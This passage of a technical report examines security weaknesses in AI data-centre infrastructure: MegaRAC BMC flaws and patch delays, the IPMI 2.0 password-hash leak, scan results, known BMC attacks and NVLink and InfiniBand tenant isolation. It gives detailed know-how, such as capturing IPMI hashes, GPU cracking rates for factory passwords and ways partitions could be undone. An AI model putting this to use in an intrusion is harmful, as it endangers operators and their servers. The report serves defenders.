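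HPE was among the first to do so, but accounts of the date differ. One release date is 20 March, but UAE Cyber Security Council's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray XD670 Servers* (2025), an alert from 18 March, already told operators to install BMC firmware 1.19 or later. Cyware's news summary, *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025), dates that firmware to 29 January. If Cyware is right, HPE had the fix ready about six weeks before AMI announced the flaw.

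Reports on Lenovo conflict too. In March, The Hacker News (2025) wrote that the company had already released updates. But a Network World article, quoted in itwbennett's Slashdot post *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw*, says that Lenovo appears to have taken until 17 April. Lenovo may have published a warning first and the firmware later. The Network World article also says that Asus patches for four motherboards appeared only in late April, although the files were dated between 12 and 28 March.

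Gigabyte's notice, *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), is dated 25 April, 45 days after AMI's. It lists four minimum firmware versions, depending on the BMC chip and board type, and says the updates "will be available" on the product pages.

An operator then has to work out which servers need the update. HPE calls its fixed version 1.19, which has no obvious relation to AMI's 12.7 or 13.5, and other manufacturers use their own numbering. Babkin said the only precise way to tell whether a particular BMC is vulnerable is to try the attack on it. On 2 July 2025, Eclypsium published a free test that does this. To avoid false alarms, the test first checks that the device runs MegaRAC and normally requires a login.

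Eclypsium says installing the firmware requires downtime. In a GPU cluster, this can disrupt work on other servers too, because a training job may use many servers at once and have to pause or restart if one drops out. Operators also worry that a failed update will leave a BMC unusable. Babkin had not seen a BMC that updates itself, and he expected that some older servers would never get a patch because their manufacturers no longer support them. New servers can also have the flaw if they left the factory before the fix, so operators need to check the BMC before putting a machine into service.

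Patches for the earlier MegaRAC flaws were slow too. NVIDIA told Eclypsium that the 2022 vulnerabilities affected its products and that it would release an update in May 2023, five months after the first disclosure. The server maker Eviden (2025) was still revising its bulletin on the 2022 and 2023 flaws two and a half years after that disclosure, issuing version 2.14 on 12 June 2025.

### The listing as a known exploited vulnerability

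In March 2025 Eclypsium knew of no attacks using CVE-2024-54085. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, citing "evidence of active exploitation". Under a standing directive, civilian federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the manufacturer's fix or another recommended protection, or to stop using the product. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but CISA urges them to prioritize listed flaws.

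Eclypsium's *A Historic First* (2025) describes this as the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue. Two Eclypsium employees had downloaded the catalogue and searched it for earlier ones. Moore, who works for a different company, also calls it the first. Attackers had already targeted BMCs, though, as researchers found the iLOBleed malware on HPE servers in 2021.

CISA has published very little about the exploitation. Its notice does not identify an attacker or a victim, or give the number of attacks. In the CVE record, CISA's assessment from 24 June adds only that exploitation was active, that attackers could automate it and that it gave them total control of the vulnerable component. The record's last update, in February 2026, includes no account of an incident. The catalogue entry reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* lists the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as "Unknown".

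A week after the listing, Asadoorian said Eclypsium had no evidence pointing to any group or country. He had asked a language model who might be responsible, and it suggested several groups linked to China, which he acknowledged was speculation. He also wanted to know what the attackers had done after bypassing the login, which would show whether they had only explored the BMCs or had gone on to the hosts.

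The listing is still good evidence that someone used the flaw against a real target. Asadoorian said a former CISA official had explained that the agency checks outside reports of attacks before adding a vulnerability. By the time of the listing, anyone could have copied the working code from Eclypsium's March post. The company had been more cautious with its earlier findings. Babkin defended publishing a test in July, saying that attackers already had the exploit and operators needed a way to find vulnerable machines.

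### What Eclypsium claimed and what it demonstrated

Eclypsium sells products that check firmware for vulnerabilities and signs of tampering, and it promotes them in its disclosures, so it has a commercial interest in making BMC flaws sound alarming. AMI confirmed the login bypass by publishing the CVE with a score of 10.0, and several manufacturers released fixes. There is less evidence for Eclypsium's warnings about physical damage to servers and reboot loops that operators cannot stop.

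Babkin demonstrated a shutdown loop using the 2023 flaws. He ran a script of about three lines on a BMC, and the server then shut itself down every ten seconds, too soon for its firmware to finish starting. He did not lock administrators out of the BMC, though he said this would not be hard to add. Eclypsium did not report spreading the attack through a data centre, so its scenario of thousands of servers rebooting beyond anyone's control is an extrapolation from one machine.

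The script also relied on running code on the BMC, which CVE-2024-54085 does not allow by itself. An attacker with only an administrator account could keep sending power-off commands from another computer, but the operator could stop them by disconnecting the management network. If the attacker had installed code on the BMC, staff might have to remove power from each server and rewrite its flash chips with special equipment.

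Eclypsium uses "physical damage" to mean two things. First, an attacker could install broken firmware that stops a board from starting. The electronics would still be intact, and a technician might be able to repair the board by reprogramming its flash chip. Second, an attacker might raise the voltage until a processor burns out. Eclypsium cites PMFault, an attack in which other researchers supplied 2.84 volts to Intel Xeon processors specified for 1.52 volts and permanently destroyed two of them. That attack required malicious BMC firmware. Eclypsium argued that the 2023 flaws would let an attacker install such firmware over the network without a login, but it did not report destroying a processor this way.

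## How widespread are BMC flaws, and have they been used in attacks?

Operators can patch the MegaRAC flaws that Eclypsium found, but they can't patch the most common BMC weakness because it is part of the IPMI 2.0 standard. In the summer of 2026, two research teams separately found between 23,000 and 25,000 BMCs on the public internet that give any caller what they need to test password guesses. One of the teams also found new flaws that let an attacker into many BMCs without a password. Attackers have used BMCs to demand ransoms and wipe disks, but few such attacks are publicly documented.

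### The password leak in IPMI 2.0

When a program logs in over IPMI 2.0, it and the BMC prove to each other that they have the same password without sending it. They first exchange session numbers, random numbers and the username. The BMC then sends a one-way hash of these values and the account's password. The program checks this hash and replies with its own, also calculated from the password.

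The flaw is that the BMC sends its code before the caller has proved anything. An attacker can start a login, keep the code and never reply. According to Moore, every input to the calculation except the password is public. The attacker can therefore run the same calculation on another computer with a guessed password, and if the result matches the code, the guess was right. One exchange per account is enough for any number of guesses. Because the login is never finished, the BMC doesn't record a failed attempt or lock the account.

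The random numbers differ for every login, so an attacker cannot prepare a table of passwords and codes in advance and has to start guessing again for each BMC. The attacker also needs a valid username, as NVIDIA's researchers confirmed, but the manufacturers' default usernames are public.

The security researcher Dan Farmer published this weakness (CVE-2013-4786) in 2013. Dell's support article *Data Domain* calls it "an inherent problem with the specification". A manufacturer could stop its BMCs from sending the code, but they would then violate the standard, and ordinary IPMI programs could not log in. The standard is unlikely to change because the companies behind IPMI plan no further updates.

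The same calculation requires the password itself, so an IPMI BMC has to store passwords in a recoverable form. Most login systems store only a hash, from which nobody can directly work out the password. Moore compared where three products keep the key that decrypts the stored passwords. OpenBMC keeps it in a file beside them. Lenovo's BMCs use a separate key for each board, kept in a security chip. Supermicro builds a single key into its firmware, so anyone with a copy of the public firmware can decrypt an account database taken from any server in that product family.

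Newer IPMI settings replace the older hash functions with SHA-256, but the BMC still sends a code derived from the password before the user has authenticated. For some years the newer settings slowed password guessing, because the public password-testing programs could not use GPUs for the SHA-256 version. Moore's team has since added GPU support to one of those programs.

Farmer also described two other ways into a BMC. One was a mode that switches off the password check, and the other was a login with an empty username. CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, a US government alert from July 2013, advised operators to disable both. Moore's team tested for all three weaknesses in 2026, on 40,634 internet hosts that answered IPMI requests:

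| Weakness published in 2013 | Hosts | Share of the 40,634 |
|---|---|---|
| BMC sends a password-derived code before login | 24,129 | 59.4% |
| BMC accepts a login with an empty username | 7,614 | 18.7% |
| BMC opens a session with the password check off | 697 | 1.7% |

The two weaknesses that operators can disable are now much rarer than the third, which they can't. About half of the hosts still list the mode that skips the password check as supported, but only 697 completed a session with it. A scan that relied on the list would have overstated the number of hosts that accept the mode almost thirtyfold.

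### Lava's scan

Lava, a data-centre security company, used Shodan to find 36,872 BMCs reachable over IPMI from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 sent a password hash to a caller who had not logged in, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Supermicro made most of the BMCs that answered.

Lava then tried to recover the passwords. On 2,340 BMCs, nearly a tenth of those that leaked, a named account such as ADMIN or root had a password from a public word list. Many of these passwords took only minutes to recover. Lava judged that about a third of all the codes it captured were recoverable, because the password was in a word list or followed a predictable factory format. Roughly one in six of the exposed BMCs also answered for an empty username that had a weak password.

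A password recovered through IPMI often also works for Redfish and the BMC's web pages, because many BMCs use one account database for all three, as Plumb (2026) explains in a Network World article. An attacker can therefore recover the Redfish password through an unused IPMI service, even if the operator does all daily work through Redfish and encrypts every connection.

Internet exposure was probably worse in 2013. Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* (2013) counted over 35,000 exposed Supermicro interfaces that November, nearly as many as Lava found across all manufacturers. Moore cites a 2013 academic census that found about 100,000 exposed controllers of all makes. The counts used different methods, but the number of exposed controllers seems to have fallen by half or more.

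Many of the remaining BMCs are online by accident. Moore told Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, that "someone messed up" is the usual explanation. If the host and the BMC share a network port, a reset or a corrupted configuration can make the BMC request its own address from whichever network the port is on. The owner may not know that the server now has a second public address.

### Why ten capital letters are no longer enough

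Rapid7 (2013) reported that Supermicro's servers all shipped with the username ADMIN and the password ADMIN, and that HP was the only common brand to give each machine a random password. Supermicro later switched to a random password for each machine to comply with California's SB-327 law. It kept the username and printed each server's password on a sticker on the chassis. The password is "exactly 10 uppercase alphabetic letters", according to Supermicro's specification as quoted by Help Net Security.

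Each of the ten positions has 26 possibilities, so there are 26¹⁰ such passwords, or about 141 trillion. Trying them all at the BMC's login page, at one per second, would take about 4.5 million years. An attacker with a captured code can test guesses as fast as their own hardware allows. Help Net Security gives an estimate of one hour for eight GPUs, the number in a single AI server. That is 39 billion guesses per second, or nearly 5 billion per GPU. On average, the attacker would find the right password after half an hour.

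A test on HPE's factory passwords suggests that this estimate is realistic. Those passwords consist of eight capital letters and digits, which allows at most 36⁸, or 2.8 trillion, combinations. A lab server with eight RTX 6000 PRO cards needed 32 seconds per captured code. If it tried every combination in that time, it made about 88 billion guesses per second, a rate at which it would try all of Supermicro's passwords in 27 minutes.

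Lava also tried this on two real servers at a US company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers. The company's published policy permits testing of its internet-facing systems. The servers had neighbouring addresses and current Supermicro X13DEM boards, and Lava's researchers recovered both passwords. Each was ten capital letters, so the provider had apparently never changed the password on the sticker. The researchers went no further and reported the problem the same day, and the provider closed the exposure. Two servers are too few to estimate how common this is among GPU providers.

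Lava notified Supermicro in June. Supermicro agreed that the attack was plausible with current GPUs. It repeated its advice to change the factory password during setup, and recommended that operators use separate management networks and access lists. It also said it would review the factory passwords for future hardware, and might make them longer or use more kinds of characters.

Making the password longer would help most. Ten characters chosen from uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits would give about 5,900 times as many combinations. The same eight GPUs could try them all in about eight months, and an attacker with a few hundred GPUs could do it in days. Sixteen uppercase letters would take the eight GPUs about 35,000 years. Neither change would affect servers already in use, whose passwords stay the same until an operator replaces them.

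HPE's older servers have the same problem in a worse form, because some of their factory passwords consist of eight digits. One GPU can try all 100 million possibilities in seconds. Moore's team found 694 iLO servers still using the factory password, at 84 organisations. Only six of them were on the public internet. Almost all were iLO4 models, and 8.6% of the iLO4 servers tested still had the factory password. The team found it on only one iLO5 and no iLO6. Moore cautions that his team never completed a search of the passwords that mix letters and digits, so the low numbers for newer models don't show that their owners changed the password.

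### runZero's study of management firmware

Moore presented runZero's study at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in Las Vegas in August 2026. The team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers and could fully unpack 168 of them with standard tools. It converted the machine code back into readable code, looked for errors and tried to disprove each suspected flaw. It ran some of the firmware in emulation and tested some of the flaws on nine physical servers from two manufacturers.

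The team confirmed 123 findings in the products of 31 manufacturers and drafted 35 advisories for eight of those manufacturers. It rated nine findings critical, 14 high and 100 medium or lower. Some findings concern equipment other than BMCs, including 20 in products from Lantronix and Eaton, which make remote-console and power equipment.

An attacker needs a valid login to exploit most of the flaws the team found. But the team also combined flaws into four chains, in three manufacturers' software, that give an attacker administrator rights without a login.

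Several of the new flaws come from mistakes in how BMC software tracks an IPMI login. The caller opens a session, names an account and proves it has the password. The software should refuse each step until the previous one is complete, but Moore found products that accepted steps out of order. Other products could compare the caller's proof with a fixed value from the firmware instead of the account's password.

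Another mistake affects open sessions. The BMC and the administrator's program agree at login to encrypt and sign their messages, but software from three manufacturers let the sender of each message declare whether it was protected. Someone who had the number of an open session could send an unprotected command, and the BMC would run it with the logged-in user's rights. AMI's Redfish flaw had a similar cause, because the BMC also relied on the sender's description of a request.

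The team also broke into HPE's iLO4 through its remote-login service rather than IPMI. A memory error in that service let them read the factory password from a chip on the board without any credentials. They then logged in as administrator with that password.

These mistakes are probably old. Moore knows of only one other flaw at this level of the protocol that has been published since 2013. Google's researchers found it in OpenBMC in 2021 (CVE-2021-39296, severity score 10.0). Researchers had mostly examined the parts that each manufacturer adds, and few had gone back to the login code.

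Language models made it practical to examine so much firmware. Between 1 July and 2 August 2026, the team's models processed 38 billion tokens, or word fragments. They generated only 161 million of these, because most of the work was rereading material. Measuring how many devices were exposed used half of the tokens, while developing exploits used only 6%.

The models' results needed checking because they varied. The team was tracking twelve possible weaknesses in one part of the iLO4 firmware, which eight models examined. All eight reported the same six weaknesses, but two others were each reported by only one model. The team therefore gave the same file to several models, counted how many agreed and set the severity ratings by hand. It also wrote up 396 failed experiments. Attackers can use the same method, since much of this firmware is available for download.

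Kerner reported that most of the flaws had no patch when Moore gave his talks. runZero lists OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu as affected.

Cisco, which is not on that list, disclosed a serious flaw in 2026. According to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*, CVE-2026-20093 let an attacker without a login change any user's password, including an administrator's. Its severity score is 9.8.

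### How many devices are open without a password

runZero scanned the public internet and an anonymised sample of its customers' internal networks. The figures below, from Moore's Black Hat slides, give the number of devices that an attacker could take over without a credential. They leave out devices that only leak a password-derived code.

| Devices scanned | Open through flaws already known | Open once the new flaws are included |
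|---|---|---|
| 125,430 on the public internet | 2,481 (2.0%) | 28,785 (22.9%) |
| 130,448 on internal networks | 10,776 (8.3%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

The devices are the same in both columns. An attacker who spent an afternoon reading Moore's advisories would gain access to about eleven times as many internet devices as before, if nobody had patched them.

The internet and internal percentages are not directly comparable. Nearly all the devices in the internal sample are BMCs, while the internet total includes about 43,000 devices that are not BMCs or that runZero could not identify. About 28,000 of the internet addresses are honeypots, which the scanner recognised and did not test. Excluding the honeypots raises the internet figure from 22.9% to about 29%, almost the same as the internal figure.

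In Moore's DEF CON slides, the share of easily exploitable devices rises from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks. These figures also count weak and default passwords, which should make them higher than the Black Hat figures. But the 21% internet figure is lower, so the two talks must have used different populations or criteria.

The share of devices with the IPMI password leak depends even more on the denominator. In one runZero count, 24,129 of the 40,634 internet hosts that answered IPMI had the leak (59.4%). In another, 23,288 of all 125,430 internet devices had it (18.6%). Lava's count of 24,650 affected devices is close to both. On internal networks, 61,817 devices had the leak, which is 47.4% of the whole sample, or 85% of the 72,996 devices that answered IPMI.

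Internal networks seem to offer an intruder more targets than the internet does. Moore suspects survivor bias in the internet figures, because a BMC with an obvious weakness is unlikely to stay on the public internet for long before somebody breaks into it or its owner notices and takes it offline. The same BMC can stay in use for years on an internal network.

The internal sample is also biased, because it comes from organisations that pay a company to find the devices on their networks. These organisations may maintain their BMCs better than average, but they may also have older or larger networks than most, so it's hard to tell whether the sample overstates or understates how common the flaws are.

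Turning off IPMI would not remove every vulnerability. In runZero's full scan, 84,765 of the 126,151 internet hosts responded to Redfish, about twice as many as responded to IPMI. The team also found flaws in Redfish and web software, at least one of which gave an attacker control of the device without a login. For 13,669 devices, the manufacturer had published the private key for encrypted connections inside its firmware. Someone with that key and a position on the network could impersonate the BMC and collect an administrator's password.

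### OpenBMC

On 15 September 2026, runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software that let attackers bypass the login and raise their privileges. Moore's August slides had already outlined two such problems. In one, OpenBMC could check a login against a default value in its code instead of the account's password. In the other, a caller could reassign a live session to a different account.

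OpenBMC matters for AI servers because NVIDIA, Supermicro and Dell all use it, and Eclypsium describes it as common in cloud companies' very large data centres. A flaw in the shared code can therefore affect servers from several manufacturers, as the MegaRAC flaws did. The September flaws are in the IPMI software, so an attacker should not be able to exploit them over the network against a product that has IPMI switched off.

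Because OpenBMC is open source, anyone can inspect a fix and build it into their own firmware. But operators still have to wait for their manufacturer to release its version, as they do with MegaRAC. Attackers can also read the patch to find the flaw, and can start working on an exploit the day the patch is published.

Manufacturers' own versions can have further flaws. An IBM security bulletin describes one in the OpenBMC firmware of its Power servers, CVE-2026-7868, that let a user with read-only access become an administrator through the BMC's web interface. IBM scored it at 6.5, assuming it doesn't affect confidentiality. That seems low for a flaw that gives someone administrator access, including the remote console and virtual boot disks.

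### Supermicro's signature check

An attacker who has recovered a Supermicro password can use all the ordinary functions of the BMC, but the signature check should still block modified firmware. Supermicro first patched that check in January 2025, after NVIDIA's report, but the fix was incomplete and led to CVE-2025-7937.

Supermicro patched that too, but in January 2026 the security company Binarly announced two more flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, that again let attackers install malicious images. So for most of a year, a BMC with every available update could still have accepted forged firmware.

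Binarly, which sells firmware security products, warns that such an implant could remain on a server in an AI cluster after an operator prepares the server for its next use. The warning describes what the flaws make possible rather than an attack the company observed.

### Attacks on record

The earliest attacks in Moore's timeline date from 2017 and 2018, when criminals began to use BMCs to get into servers. According to Moore, CVE-2017-12542, a flaw in HPE's iLO, became the most exploited iLO bug. He also lists JungleSec, a 2018 ransomware campaign, among the cases in which attackers entered through management interfaces. Criminals can install ransomware through a BMC's remote console, so they didn't need modified firmware.

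iLOBleed, the malware on HPE's iLO4 that faked its own firmware upgrades, was more sophisticated. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz described it in 2021, and Moore estimates that it had been in place since about 2020. It could wipe the host's disks on command, and it survived when administrators reinstalled the operating system. An administrator who restored the server from a backup could therefore lose the data again. Among the publicly known cases, iLOBleed is the clearest evidence that someone has written permanent malware for a BMC and used it on working servers.

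In June 2025, CISA listed the MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, as exploited in attacks but gave no details of what the attackers did.

During its 2026 scan, Lava found another case, a ransom note on the login page of an exposed iLO4. The attacker claimed that the server's data was encrypted and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Lava could not confirm that anything on the disks was encrypted. An attacker who can edit the notice on a login page can probably also restart the server and boot it from another disk, but some criminals just post a threat and hope that the owner pays.

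This list is short for a weakness that has been public for thirteen years, especially since free tools to exploit it have existed since the month it was published. Perhaps few attackers ever reach the networks that hold most BMCs, as Eclypsium's Babkin suggested. runZero's internal figures fit this explanation, because they show that little would stop an attacker who reached those networks.

Attacks may also go unnoticed. In a blog post that Plumb quotes, Michael Katchinskiy, Lava's head of security research, points out that most security tools monitor only the operating system and what runs on it. In most known cases, the attackers either wanted the victim to notice or destroyed data, which the victim was bound to notice. An attacker who only copied data would have good reason to leave the server running normally.

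### GPU servers and model weights

None of these scans counted GPU servers. A BMC often reveals its manufacturer, and sometimes the motherboard model, before login, but an outsider can't tell from this which cards are installed or what data they hold. Kerner reports that some of the affected devices manage a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware behind a web login with no password. This report and Lava's two servers at the GPU provider show that some AI hardware is exposed, but not how much.

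It is also hard to tell who runs an exposed server. runZero tried to match 87,735 BMCs with the hosts they manage and succeeded for 2,758, or about 3%. An internet address may lead to a hosting company, whose customer could be anyone from a student to an AI developer.

The clusters that hold the most valuable models are probably the least visible. If their operators follow NVIDIA's advice, the BMCs are on isolated networks that internet scans can't reach. runZero's internal sample covers some private networks, but Moore's figures don't separate AI clusters from ordinary company servers. The share of vulnerable BMCs in those clusters could be far below 29%, because the machines are new and expensive and have dedicated staff. It could also be higher, because operators buy thousands of identical servers and are reluctant to interrupt them for updates.

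No theft of model weights through a BMC is publicly known, and Moore's list of observed attacks includes none. But a thief would have had good reason to keep the server running and delete the logs, and the operator's security software would probably not have been monitoring the BMC. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

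## How does a fabric manager control the links between GPUs?

A fabric manager determines which GPUs can exchange data and which route the data takes. A large NVIDIA cluster can have three layers of such software. NVIDIA Fabric Manager sets up the NVLink connections inside one server, a rack-scale version does the same for 72 GPUs, and a subnet manager runs the InfiniBand network between racks. Someone who controls any of these layers can stop jobs and change which GPUs can communicate. That control alone doesn't appear to expose the contents of GPU memory, but it can remove one of the barriers protecting those contents.

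### NVIDIA Fabric Manager inside one server

Fabric Manager sets up a memory fabric in which GPUs can read and write each other's memory directly. On servers with V100 or A100 GPUs, it must first train the links, which means preparing the circuits at both ends to exchange data. Links on H100 and later servers train automatically.

Fabric Manager then sets the routes. Each H100 has 18 links, which lead to four NVSwitch chips. Each switch has a routing table that determines where it forwards data from each GPU. Without a route to another GPU, a GPU cannot access that GPU's memory over NVLink. On H100 and older servers, Fabric Manager fills in these tables without the NVLink Subnet Manager.

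According to NVIDIA, a fatal error on the link between a GPU and a switch aborts the jobs on that GPU. An administrator must then reset that GPU and every other GPU in the affected jobs. This applies to servers up to the H100 generation, because the B200 and B300 report switch errors through a different tool.

If Fabric Manager stops on an H100 server, running jobs continue, but new ones usually fail to launch. On an A100 server, the administrator can choose to have running jobs aborted as well.

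### Four modes

An operator can rent out an eight-GPU server whole or divide it into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called a hypervisor runs them and gives each one its own share of the processors, memory and GPUs. Fabric Manager has four modes for these arrangements:

| Mode | Where Fabric Manager runs | Who controls the switches | What a tenant's machine sees |
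|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | The host's operating system | Whoever administers the host | All GPUs and the switches |
| Full passthrough | The tenant's virtual machine | The tenant, within limits that the hypervisor enforces | Its GPUs and switches |
| Shared NVSwitch | A separate service virtual machine | The operator | Its GPUs only |
| vGPU | The host that runs the virtual machines | The operator | Virtual GPUs only |

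In bare-metal mode, the server has only one tenant, so Fabric Manager doesn't need to separate tenants. A tenant with administrator rights on the host can stop or reconfigure Fabric Manager, but this affects only the eight GPUs the tenant is renting.

Full passthrough is harder to secure because the tenant's machine is given the switches that are supposed to confine it. The hypervisor must block the unused links at both ends, on the GPU and on the switch, and filter the tenant's access to the switch's settings. It must also stop the tenant's other devices from reaching the switches, since they could bypass the filter and change the settings.

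This mode can also reduce bandwidth. In a two-GPU virtual machine on an A100 server, each GPU can use only two of its twelve links. For H100 servers, NVIDIA's table of passthrough configurations lists only virtual machines with one or eight GPUs.

NVIDIA recommends the shared NVSwitch mode, which gives virtual machines with two or four GPUs their full bandwidth. In this mode, trusted software rather than the tenants' machines controls the switches that separate tenants, as the company's guide requires. The vGPU mode follows the same principle. The switches start by blocking all communication between GPUs, and the operator enables communication for one partition at a time.

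### The service virtual machine

In shared NVSwitch mode, the hypervisor assigns all the switches to a small virtual machine that runs permanently. Fabric Manager runs inside it and accepts requests to list the possible partitions, activate one or deactivate one. NVIDIA's own version of this virtual machine has two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory.

By default, only programs on the same machine can connect to Fabric Manager. To connect, a program supplies an address and a timeout, but the interface has no password field. Who can change the partitions therefore depends mainly on who can run programs inside the service virtual machine.

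The tenants' machines can't see the switches, but from the H100 onward, a tenant's GPUs send Fabric Manager special packets over NVLink to obtain their link settings. The GPUs also use these packets to adjust the switches for NVLink SHARP, in which the switches do part of the calculation. NVIDIA's drivers and firmware handle the exchange, so the operator has nothing to configure. But because the packets come from hardware that a tenant is using, the tenant might be able to exploit a flaw in the code that processes them.

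On A100 servers, the hypervisor attaches the GPUs to the service virtual machine while Fabric Manager trains their links. It then hands the GPUs to the tenant without resetting them, because a reset would deactivate the links. Someone who controlled the service virtual machine might therefore be able to tamper with a GPU just before the tenant received it. H100 and later servers don't need to attach the GPUs to the service virtual machine to train the links.

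### Dividing one server between two tenants

OpenNebula, which makes private cloud software, documents how an administrator splits a server's eight GPUs into two groups of four. Fabric Manager offers 15 predefined partitions on this server: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two GPUs each, and eight with a single GPU each.

Suppose tenant A needs four GPUs. On an H100 server, the hypervisor chooses the partition with GPUs 1 to 4, asks Fabric Manager to activate it, and starts A's virtual machine with those GPUs attached. It does the same for tenant B with GPUs 5 to 8. OpenNebula's audit of the switches then shows this number of links between the GPUs:

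| | A's GPUs (1–4) | B's GPUs (5–8) |
|---|---|---|
| **A's GPUs (1–4)** | 18 | 0 |
| **B's GPUs (5–8)** | 0 | 18 |

Each tenant has full bandwidth within its own group and no NVLink path to the other group. The audit tool reads the routing tables in the switches, so it can reveal mistakes that would not show up in Fabric Manager's list of partitions. NVIDIA recommends using it when partitions change but does not support it on the B200 and B300.

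If the hypervisor now requested the eight-GPU partition, Fabric Manager would reject the request because the GPUs are in use. When tenant A leaves, the hypervisor shuts down A's machine and has Fabric Manager deactivate the partition, which removes the routes. The hypervisor then resets the four GPUs, unless the shutdown already reset them. Tenant B's work can continue throughout.

The hypervisor also has to attach the right GPUs to each tenant's virtual machine. On H100 and later servers, Fabric Manager's partition list identifies each GPU by its position on the board and leaves its PCIe address blank, so the hypervisor has to match each position to a PCIe address. If it mixed up two GPUs, tenant A could receive one that Fabric Manager had connected to tenant B's GPUs.

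OpenNebula's administrators do all this from one console. Each command goes to the service virtual machines on every available host unless the administrator names a particular host. Administrators can also run any other command inside those machines, so an intruder with access to the console could control every NVSwitch that OpenNebula manages.

### What happens when Fabric Manager restarts

The switches store the routes, so traffic continues to flow if Fabric Manager crashes. Both tenants in the example could keep working, but the operator could not activate or release a partition until Fabric Manager was running again.

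After a restart, Fabric Manager's saved information may be out of date because tenants may have left in the meantime. In its recovery mode, it waits up to 60 seconds for the hypervisor to send a list of active partitions, and rejects all other partition requests until the list arrives. If no list arrives in time, Fabric Manager exits. Otherwise, it makes sure that routing is enabled only for the listed partitions. If the hypervisor left out tenant B by mistake, B's GPUs would presumably lose their connections.

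Restarting the whole service virtual machine is more disruptive, because it reinitializes the switches and affects every active partition. Shutting it down leaves the routes in place as long as the hypervisor doesn't reset the switches, but nothing then monitors them for errors. NVIDIA advises against leaving tenants' machines in this state for long.

### Rack-scale NVLink systems

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 extends NVLink from one server to a whole rack. It has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs, and nine switch trays. The rack's 72 GPUs form one domain, NVIDIA's term for a set of machines that can communicate over NVLink. Traffic to other racks uses InfiniBand, according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*.

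The control software runs on the switch trays, under an operating system called NVOS. One switch, usually the first in the rack, runs the NMX Controller, which includes Fabric Manager and the NVLink Subnet Manager. Administrators manage partitions with NVOS commands or with other software that sends requests to the controller. NMX Telemetry collects measurements, and NMX Manager provides central monitoring of the switches. Because this software is not on the compute trays, a tenant with full control of a compute tray doesn't automatically control the fabric.

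The rack normally starts with all 72 GPUs in a default partition, so any of them can communicate. If an operator turns this default off, no GPUs can communicate over NVLink until an administrator creates a user partition for them. The control software sets routes and fabric addresses on the GPUs to keep memory traffic inside the partition (NVIDIA, 2025). A GPU can belong to only one partition at a time, partitions do not share links, and no partition can extend beyond its domain. GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them, according to NVIDIA's manual for the switches' operating system.

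NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to divide a rack in half. The administrator deletes the default partition, creates two empty ones and adds 36 GPUs to each. In the example, the new partition numbers did not appear correctly until the administrator reset the GPUs. NVIDIA also recommends resetting a GPU whenever it joins a partition, to clear its memory and any routing information from its previous partition.

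NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts workloads, and advises operators to pause jobs and schedule a maintenance window. It also says NVLink partitions do not isolate tenants on other networks or in shared storage. Some operators may not need NVLink partitions, since NVIDIA says the job scheduler and a service called IMEX often provide enough isolation.

IMEX lets programs share GPU memory between machines over NVLink. One machine exports an area of memory, and another imports it. NVIDIA describes the isolation this provides between jobs as "driver-level", meaning it depends on software on the compute trays. The switches would still carry traffic between two jobs in the same partition. This isolation may be acceptable for two teams in one company, but a tenant who rents bare metal can replace the driver on its own machines.

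Some operators let tenants assign GPUs to partitions themselves. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes software that lets tenants manage "logical partitions" without knowing how the rack is wired, while the operator sets up the NMX Controller.

If the controller restarts, existing NVLink traffic continues and Fabric Manager restores the partitions from its saved records. It undoes any unfinished partition creation and completes any unfinished deletion. Rebooting the switch tray that hosts the controller, however, aborts jobs with traffic through that tray. In a single-rack system, the failure of one switch tray cuts off NVLink for every GPU in every partition, so partitions do not protect tenants from each other's outages.

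An operator can also configure Fabric Manager to erase its saved partitions when it restarts. If the default partition is enabled as well, all the GPUs return to it. Someone who can change these settings and restart the software could therefore remove the boundaries between all the tenants in a rack.

### InfiniBand and the subnet manager

InfiniBand's main advantage for AI is remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network adapter move data directly into another machine's memory with little work for the processors. Oracle, which rents out GB200 machines connected by InfiniBand, notes that RDMA can reach GPU memory as well as ordinary memory.

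A program called the subnet manager assigns InfiniBand addresses and routes over the same network that carries the tenants' data. An InfiniBand adapter must be able to communicate with it from the start. Ethernet clusters can be stricter. Oracle's older ones, for example, give a server no access to the cluster network until a separate system has authenticated it.

InfiniBand separates tenants with partition keys. Every data packet carries a 16-bit key, with 15 bits to identify the partition and one to show whether the sender is a full or limited member. Members of a partition can all communicate with each other, except that two limited members cannot. All devices belong to a default partition so that the subnet manager can reach them. Oracle makes tenants' adapters limited members of this partition, so they can reach the subnet manager but not other tenants. Each tenant's adapters are also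 full members of that tenant's own partition. NVIDIA recommends the same arrangement.

Both the adapter and the switch enforce the partition keys. The adapter's firmware allows only the partitions the subnet manager has assigned, and Oracle's adapters accept only signed firmware, so a tenant cannot install a modified version. The switch checks packets again when they enter and leave, drops those with the wrong key and alerts the subnet manager.

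The subnet manager identifies adapters by a 64-bit hardware identifier. Oracle found that a bare-metal tenant with administrator rights can change this identifier and impersonate another tenant's adapter. At best, the subnet manager would detect the duplicate and disable both adapters, disconnecting the innocent tenant too. Oracle therefore records the identifiers in the factory and gives the subnet manager a complete map of the network. If an identifier appears at the wrong port, the subnet manager disables only that port.

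### Unauthorised subnet managers and the keys that stop them

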